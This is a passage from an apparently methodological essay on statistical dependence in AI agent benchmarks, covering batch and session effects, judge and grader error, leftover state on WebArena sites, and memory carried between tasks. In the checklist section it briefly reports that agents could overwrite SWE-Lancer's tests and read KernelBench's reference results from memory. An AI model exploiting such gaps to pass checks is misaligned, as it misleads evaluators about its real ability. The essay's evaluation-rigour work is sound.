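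Individual recordings' scores vary around their batch's level with a standard deviation of 0.89. An average over 190 recordings, the typical batch size, therefore has a standard error of 0.065. Batches differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.20, about three times that standard error, although some of this variation is steady improvement.

Between releases, the agent's level moved by an estimated 0.086 standard deviations per week. At that rate, after five weeks without testing, the firm could not tell whether a change as large as its biggest release effect had occurred. The five-week figure is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, and it depends on the step in late May. Without that step, the remaining batches are consistent with an agent that changed only at releases.

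### Four batches are four observations

Zhang and Esposito measure the effect of a release by comparing the two batches after it with the two before. Scores rose by 0.20 around the April release. Assuming the recordings are independent gives a standard error of 0.07 and a p-value of 0.008, while clustering them by batch gives a p-value of 0.29.

The second figure is closer to the truth because whatever shifts a batch shifts all its recordings together. A batch here corresponds to a session on a benchmark. More recordings would make the estimate of each batch's level more precise, but there would still be only four batches.

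Given the dates of the April comparison, Zara's drift between releases of 0.086 per week would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 0.12 even if the firm had released nothing. Including this drift doubles the standard error from 0.07 to 0.14, so the rise of 0.20 is only 1.5 standard errors.

Four batches also give only a rough estimate of how much batches normally vary. The two pairs provide two degrees of freedom, so a difference must exceed 4.3 estimated standard errors to be significant, compared with about 2 in a large sample. A shuffling test is even weaker, because its p-value can never fall below one in three, however much the agent improved. There are six ways to choose which two of the four batches count as the later ones, and each choice has a mirror image with an equally large difference. Zhang and Esposito rightly treat their release comparisons as rough magnitudes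 and mark none as significant.

### Two campaigns that disagree

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, by Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), contains a possible example of a session effect on a fixed set of tasks. The team ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times per task on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that grades each result as a pass, a partial success or a failure. They call a task "varied" if its five results do not all get the same grade. In one campaign, 22 of 87 tasks varied (25.3 percent). Another campaign used the same configuration on 50 of those 87 tasks, and 23 varied (46.0 percent). At the rate in the 87-task campaign, a random draw of 50 tasks would include about 13 that varied.

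Some disagreement is normal because the label is noisy. A task that the agent passes 90 percent of the time counts as varied in 41 percent of campaigns. But if the noise is independent, the gap between the observed and expected number of varied tasks has a standard deviation of at most about 4, so chance would produce a gap of 10 less than one time in a hundred.

A session effect is possible, but only if conditions in the second campaign were noisier throughout or changed between its five runs. The label records disagreement among the five runs in one campaign, so a shift that lowered all five results alike would change the score without making them disagree much more.

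Grouping the tasks by their originally recorded grades suggests something else. In the next table, "change" is the average difference between the repeated scores and the recorded score across the varied tasks.

| Recorded grade | Varied, 87-task campaign | Varied, 50-task campaign | Change, 87 tasks | Change, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Partial | 9 of 36 | 9 of 19 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
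| Fail | 8 of 36 | 9 of 16 | +0.48 | +0.47 |

Fresh runs would be unlikely to reproduce both the counts and the changes this closely. The 50 tasks appear to include nearly all the tasks whose results varied in the larger set, with mostly the same results, and the 37 omitted tasks appear to have been nearly all stable. That could happen if the selection favoured tasks with varying results or if the second campaign reused runs from the first.

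This is only an inference from summary figures. Sediqin and colleagues describe the campaigns as independent and the 50 tasks as a random draw, balanced by difficulty and recorded grade. The balancing explains why all 15 recorded passes are in the smaller set, but it would raise the expected number of varied tasks only slightly, to 13.3. A list of the varied tasks in each campaign would probably settle the question. Without that list, the disagreement is poor evidence that sessions differ.

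### A baseline that repeated itself

Nguyen (2026) built a test kit for small coding agents and reports the opposite result in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*. In each of two separate sessions, an unchanged agent based on Google's Gemma 4 E4B model attempted 128 bug-fixing tasks four times each. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other.

If noise is independent across tasks, the variation within tasks implies a standard deviation of 5.2 solved runs for one session's total and 7.4 for the difference between two sessions. The observed difference of 6 is 0.8 standard deviations, about what independent noise would produce. On another set of 48 tasks with two attempts each, the same agent solved 19, 21 and 20 of 96 runs in three sessions, which also shows no sign of extra variation.

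The first pair of sessions provides limited evidence. Even if session shifts had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, two totals would be this close about one time in five. All five sessions together make shifts above roughly 2.2 points unlikely, but a shift of 1 point would have gone unnoticed.

The set-up also removed many of the usual causes of session shifts. The model ran on a single workstation with fixed software, and each job had its own container without network access. These are close to the conditions under which independence should hold, so the result is reassuring for locally hosted models but provides little evidence about hosted models that a provider can change overnight.

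### Human reviewers as a source of shared error

In the Zara study, a second reviewer joined in May and from then on scored about half of every batch. He scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer on the same batches. As a result, the raw average rose by only 0.13 between 9 May and 10 August, while the average adjusted for reviewers rose by 0.48.

Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment because the first reviewer scored part of every batch. The adjustment assumes a constant gap between the two reviewers, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches, more than chance would explain. It was smallest in the batch of 1 June, just after the unexplained step, so the adjustment probably makes that batch look about 0.13 too good on the first reviewer's scale. Reviewer drift may therefore have made the step look larger. It does not explain the improvement over the whole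 period, which is slightly larger in the first reviewer's scores alone.

If both reviewers had become more lenient together, comparing their scores would not have shown it, and a rise in scores could have come from either a better agent or softer marking. Support tickets offer some outside evidence because reviewers have no influence on them. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which supports a real improvement. A more direct check would be to mix some old recordings into each new batch without telling the reviewers, since any change in the scores of those recordings could come only from the reviewers.

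### Separating judge noise from agent noise

Repeating a grade is cheap when a language model does the grading. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) uses repeated grading to separate two sources of noise. The benchmark has 258 scenarios in which an agent must read images and operate simulated apps for a user played by another language model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then judges the complete record of each attempt.

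For two agents, they repeated everything three times, with a new attempt, a new simulated conversation and a new judgment each time. Separately, they kept one set of records fixed and had the judge grade it three times. The standard deviations of the overall scores, in percentage points, were:

| Agent | Full repetition | Regrading only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

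A full repetition contains noise from the judge, the agent and the simulated user, so subtracting the judge's variance should leave the variance from the other two. For GPT-5.4 this leaves a standard deviation of √(1.21² − 0.95²), or 0.75 points. For Kimi 2.6 it gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three repetitions are too few for the subtraction, since the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The data still suggest that the judge contributes a substantial part of the noise between runs.

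Ma and colleagues report only the overall scores, so the regrading does not establish whether the judge's noise is independent across tasks. If the noise is independent, a spread of 0.8 to 0.95 points means that two gradings disagree on roughly 3 to 5 percent of the records. An evaluator who had the individual verdicts from each grading could run the variance-ratio test on the judge alone, treating gradings as runs.

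### Why constant leniency escapes the check

A judge's constant leniency or strictness shifts every grading of the same records by the same amount, so it doesn't change the spread between gradings. The same is true of a faulty unit test.

Ma and colleagues found a large error of this kind by comparing the judge with people. On 100 records, the majority of three human experts passed 44, while the judge passed 34. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When three judge models graded the same records, an agent's highest and lowest scores were 3 to 12 points apart. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8 percent with the default judge and 58.5 percent with a Qwen model, so switching between these judges from one session to the next could change the score by almost ten points even if the agent stayed the same. Zhang and Esposito accordingly recommend treating each version of a judge model as a different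 rater.

Using the same judge for two agents removes its leniency from the comparison only if the judge is equally lenient to both. Kimi 2.6 leads Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 7.8 points with the default judge and by 14.3 with the Qwen judge, although the ranking of the agents hardly changes.

Graders that use no language model can have constant errors too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports one in its own scoring software for τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. To find the correct final state of the database, the grading function ran the reference solution in the agent's own environment and did not undo the changes. The software then graded each episode a second time, using the state left by the reference solution instead of the agent's. Correcting the error lowered the success rate over 4,320 episodes from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. Individual agents' rates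 fell by between 24 and 34 points, which changed the top-ranked agent.

Repeating that second reading would have given the same wrong answer. Replaying the recorded actions on a clean database revealed the error. The study also uses a simpler safeguard, which is to grade an episode in which the agent does nothing and confirm that it fails. For a judge model, the equivalent is a fixed set of records with human labels. Regrading that set in every session reveals drift, and comparing the judge's verdicts with the labels reveals constant leniency.

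### Scheduling a comparison

Two studies from 2026 acknowledge that they compared conditions run at different times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, three coding agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, and each agent ran 52 times with each of two models. The runs with the smaller model took place the day before those with the larger one. The larger model's programs scored 0.0091 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 7.1 standard errors if all the runs are independent.

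The comparison still has only one session per model. If each day shifted all its runs by a common amount with a standard deviation of 0.0032, less than a third of the typical variation between single runs, the gain would barely reach the usual threshold for significance. There is no direct evidence of such a shift, but the models ran on hosted services whose software and load could have changed. The finding that one agent, pi, gained more from the larger model than the other two did is safer, because a daily shift that affected all three agents alike would cancel in that comparison.

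The second study, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tested the effect of putting some of the agent's documents in Chinese. Translating only the tool descriptions and translating all three kinds of document gave results 1.11 points apart, but the two conditions ran in different periods. Even before allowing for shifts between periods, the experiment had only a 17 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The study sensibly reports the ranking of the two conditions as an observation and draws no conclusion from it.

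Running both agents in the same session, ideally with their requests mixed, avoids this problem. If the agents must take turns, their order can bias the comparison. Suppose a service slows down steadily, so that each run scores half a point lower than the one before. In the order A, B, agent A gains a half-point lead just by running first. In the order A, B, B, A, both agents have the same average position, so the decline lowers their average scores equally. Starting the next session with B also balances effects that the first agent leaves behind, such as a partly used request quota.

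Each session should include a fresh run of the baseline, because an old score includes the shift from its own session. Sharing one baseline run among several candidates saves money, but any noise in that run affects every comparison. In Nguyen's first session on the 48 tasks, all five changed versions of the agent beat the baseline. The baseline had 19 solved runs in that session, its lowest score of three sessions, and a baseline score that is low by chance makes every candidate look better. If all the scores have equal and independent noise, two leads over the same baseline have a correlation of 0.5, so the five leads are not independent evidence that the changes helped.

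Balancing a single session does not cancel the effects of conditions that favour one agent over the other. The following table compares four schedules with six runs of each agent on 500 tasks. It assumes independent noise of 1.26 points per run, a session shift common to both agents with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a further shift of 0.5 points specific to each agent.

| Schedule | Standard error of the difference (points) | Typical 95% margin from session differences (points) |
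|---|---|---|
| A on one day, B on another | 2.4 | Not available |
| Both in one session | 1.0 | Not available |
| Both in three sessions, two runs each | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| Both in six sessions, one run each | 0.78 | 2.0 |

Most of the gain in precision comes from running the agents in the same session. Adding sessions reduces the standard error only a little further, but it makes the standard error measurable. With one session, the standard error estimated from the spread between runs is 0.73 points whether or not the agents' own conditions changed that day.

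To calculate the margin, the evaluator subtracts B's average from A's in each session and treats these differences as the whole sample. Three sessions therefore give a sample of three, even if they contain thousands of task results. This is why the margin is so wide with three sessions and much narrower with six, although the number of runs is the same. A sign test, which uses only the winner of each session, needs at least six sessions to reach significance. If A wins all six, the p-value is 0.03, while five wins out of five give 0.06.

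## Web tasks that share a site and agents that carry memory between tasks

Server faults and drifting graders affect many tasks at once because the tasks share outside conditions. Tasks can also affect one another directly, when an agent's work on one task changes something a later task depends on. The change may be in the environment, such as a deleted post on a shared website, or in the agent's own memory. This carryover breaks one of the conditions for independence.

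### Changes left behind on a shared site

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks for agents to carry out on a map and on working copies of an online shop, a shop-management system, a discussion forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. (A different Zhou led the LeetCode study.) In many tasks the agent only looks something up, such as when the user last bought shampoo. In others it places orders, writes posts, deletes reviews or changes settings, and the site keeps these changes after the task ends.

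Suppose one task asks the agent to delete a scammer's reviews, and a later one asks how many reviews a product has. If the agent succeeds at the first task, the true answer to the second changes, and a grader that checks for the original number will reject a correct count. This creates a negative correlation between success on the two tasks. The correlation can also be positive, for example when an agent deletes the wrong reviews and fails both tasks as a result.

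If the task order is fixed, a change that the agent makes in every run only lowers the later task's pᵢ, as a strict memory limit does.

A change left over from one task adds little noise to the total score if it affects only a few later tasks. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent changes a setting that makes ten later tasks fail, each of which it would otherwise pass half the time. The resulting shift in the total has a standard deviation of 2.5 tasks. With v = 0.08, independent noise on 812 tasks has a standard deviation of 8.1 tasks, and adding the shift raises this to about 8.4. If the setting made 100 tasks fail instead, the standard deviation of the total would be about 26 tasks.

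### When the sites start fresh

Each WebArena site runs in its own container. To reset a site, the evaluator deletes the container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes a few seconds to a minute. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out that many tasks don't need a reset because they only read data. According to a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, users should reset the environment after evaluating all 812 examples.

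*Environment Maps* (2026), which used WebArena, likewise reset the containers before each evaluation run. By its counts, each of the five sites has between 106 and 187 tasks of its own, so the last tasks in a run may run on a site that more than a hundred earlier tasks have used.

BrowserGym, a software package for testing web agents on several benchmarks, resets the sites between agents and relies on task order within each agent's run. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), the package includes a dependency graph for WebArena that specifies which tasks should run before others. Its companion tool AgentLab can follow this graph, but then it can run only two to four tasks at once, compared with up to 20 on a laptop for benchmarks without such constraints. Two agents using the same site at the same time can also interfere with each other, for example by changing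 each other's shopping carts.

Running the tasks in sequence doesn't remove every link between them. AgentLab relaunches tasks up to three times after system failures. If the agent had already placed an order before the failure, the new attempt may start with that order in the account.

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* treats the randomness of language models as a minor concern because it is "independent and identically distributed" noise, but reports no test of this. The model's word choices may fit that description, but if they change a site that later tasks use, the task results can still depend on one another.

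Other benchmarks restore the environment much more often. τ-bench, which simulates customers, re-initializes its database. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) reports that MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, restores the device before every task. In the same study, agents went through 108 WebArena tasks in three rounds, and the sites returned to their initial state only between rounds. Resetting one site before each of WebArena's 812 tasks would take at most about 13.5 hours, and an evaluator could save much of that time by resetting only after tasks that change data.

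### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist found

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. One item, meant to keep tasks independent, checks whether the benchmark fully clears old data and state before each new task. Another checks whether the agent is isolated from the correct answers.

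Nine of the ten benchmarks passed the item on leftover state. The exception was BIRD, in which agents write database queries. BIRD doesn't open its database as read-only or restore it between runs, so one query could alter the data that later queries read. OSWorld passed because it uses virtual machines, and GAIA passed because its tasks don't change their environment.

WebArena's pass seems generous. The assessment bases it on the containers clearing the state "between runs", but the item is about every new task, and WebArena's instructions call for a reset only after the full set of tasks. The assessment also describes two ways tasks could interfere with each other. WebArena checks only the parts of a site that matter for the current task, so an agent can pass while making a stray change that spoils a later one. The copy of Reddit also limits how often agents can use it, so heavy use during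 one task could block the next.

Eight benchmarks passed the item on isolation from the answers. SWE-Lancer failed because agents could overwrite its tests. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, failed because it ran the reference program first and left the results in memory, where the agent's program could read them. Zhu and colleagues use KernelBench as an example of leftover state, although they score the problem only under isolation from the answers.

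### Agents that learn from earlier test tasks

Even if every site is reset before every task, results can depend on one another if the agent remembers what happened. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, built an agent that stores reusable routines, which they call workflows. In its online setting, the agent learns from the test tasks themselves:

1. The agent attempts the next task with its current memory.
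2. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If the verdict is yes, the agent extracts workflows from the attempt, such as how to find a place by its name.
4. It adds these workflows to its memory and moves on.

The agent solved 35.5 percent of WebArena's tasks, compared with 23.5 percent for the BrowserGym agent it was based on. On the map tasks, its success rate rose quickly over the first 40 tasks and then levelled off. The agent also built new workflows from earlier ones. After learning to find a place by name, it used that workflow as the first part of another for looking up a place's zip code.

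An early success or mistake can therefore affect the agent's results on many later tasks. The judge may accept a failed attempt, and Wang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting workflows can lower performance.

Learn2Play Bench, the set of games with hidden rules, tests several such memory methods. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent that rewrites its own instructions added a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Li and colleagues found that keeping the complete record of past games sometimes worked better than summarizing it, because the agent could recheck the evidence and correct a wrong conclusion.

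### One lesson and 49 later tasks

Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of passing each of 50 tasks. If it passes task 1, it stores a lesson that raises its success rate on the other 49 tasks to 50 percent. Otherwise it never learns the lesson. The table compares this agent with two others for which the lesson does not depend on chance:

| Lesson | Average tasks passed | SD (tasks) | SD (points) |
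|---|---|---|---|
| Never available | 20.0 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Always available after task 1 | 24.9 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Learned only by passing task 1 | 22.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

Passing task 1 adds one pass for that task and an average of 4.9 on later tasks, a difference of 5.9 passes. The agent passes task 1 with probability 0.4, so this difference contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 5.9², or 8.4, to the variance of the total. The other 49 tasks' own noise contributes 12.0, so the standard deviation is √20.3, or 4.5 tasks. With the same average pass rates, the independence formula gives 3.5.

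A longer benchmark makes the discrepancy worse. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation is 5.5 points, while the independence formula gives 2.2.

The example gives the agent only one chance to learn. If any later success taught the same lesson, the agent would usually learn it within the first few tasks, and variation in when it did so would add a standard deviation of only 0.2 tasks. Luck in what the agent remembers matters most when the agent can't easily recover from it. The gem rule, for example, discouraged the attempts that would have disproved it.

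### Treating a whole pass as one observation

A lesson the agent stores during one task can affect its results on every later task, so 50 tasks in one ordered pass do not give 50 independent observations. Separate passes are independent if each starts with clean sites and an empty memory and outside conditions don't make their scores correlated. The standard error should then come from the spread of scores across passes.

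Agent Workflow Memory keeps a separate memory for each website, so one WebArena run contains five passes, one per site. It scored between 12.8 and 30.7 points higher on the five sites than a version of the BrowserGym agent that sees pages in the same format. If each site counts as one observation, the average gain is 17.8 points with a standard error of 3.3 (p = 0.006), so the improvement looks real even with only five observations. Its size is less certain because the baseline's published overall score of 15.0 percent is too low to be consistent with its scores on the individual sites.

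Xu and Wang (2026), in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, tested the memory agent MEMCRYST on 600 text-based household tasks from the benchmark ALFWorld. In four shuffled orders, it scored between 57.5 and 63.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If the tasks were independent, the expected standard deviation would be at most 2.0 points, and even at that maximum, chance would produce a spread this large about 9 percent of the time. If differences in task difficulty halve the noise variance, as in Wang's rule of thumb, that probability falls below 1 percent. Four passes are a small sample, but they suggest that results within a pass depend on one another.

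Most of Xu and Wang's other results come from a single run. MEMCRYST, which stores both facts and skills, scored 63.2 percent, compared with 59.8 for a version with memory only and 50.5 for one with skills only. If each score has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 4.2. The 3.3-point gain over memory alone could easily be luck, but the 12.7-point gain over skills alone probably is not. All three versions used the same task order, which may cancel some of this noise.

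### What task order changes

Reruns that always use the same task order will not show how the order affects scores. In *LifeMem* (2026), a memory agent based on GPT-4o mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks came one after another and 39.6 when the order was random. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3. A score from grouped tasks may therefore not predict how the agent will do when requests arrive in a mixed order.

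*Speculate with Memory* (2026) compares the effect of task order with and without memory, although it measures how accurately a system predicts the next step of an agent's run instead of whether the agent succeeds. In the control without memory, accuracy differed by at most 1.6 points across three task orders, and by less than one point on five of six benchmarks. Order mattered more with memory, especially on ALFWorld and the planning benchmark PDDL.

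Freezing an agent's memory before the test prevents test tasks from influencing one another through it, but the scores still depend on what the agent happened to learn beforehand, as with the evolved agents in RecurSciBench. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the training tasks with different seeds, froze each final memory and tested it on the same programming problems. For two existing memory methods, the scores varied noticeably with the training order.

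### Checking for carry-over

Four checks can detect carry-over, and each tells the evaluator something different:

- Reset the sites and the memory, then repeat the whole pass several times in the same order. A variance ratio well above 1 suggests carry-over, though a bad day on the server could have the same effect.
- Shuffle the order and run each order at least twice. If scores differ more between orders than between repeats of one order, the order matters. On WebArena, the shuffled order must respect the dependency graph, or the evaluator must reset the sites before each task. Otherwise the shuffle can create conflicts that the normal order avoids.
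- Run each task alone, with a clean site and an empty memory, and compare its pass rate with its rate in the full pass. For an agent without memory, a difference suggests leftover changes. For an agent with memory, the difference also includes the benefit that the memory is meant to provide.
- Inspect what each task leaves behind. Comparing a site's database before and after a task reveals changes that the task did not require, and a log of stored lessons identifies the later tasks that used them.

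Running tasks alone requires many attempts. If an agent passes a task half the time, and makes ten attempts alone and ten with other tasks, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Grouping tasks that read the same data and comparing the group averages is more practical.

A memory log can show how many times an agent was given a particular lesson. In one of Xu and Wang's ALFWorld runs, a single skill for placing objects entered the agent's prompt in 201 of 600 tasks, and the agent succeeded in 155 of those 201. To find out how many of those successes the skill caused, an evaluator would have to rerun the tasks without it.
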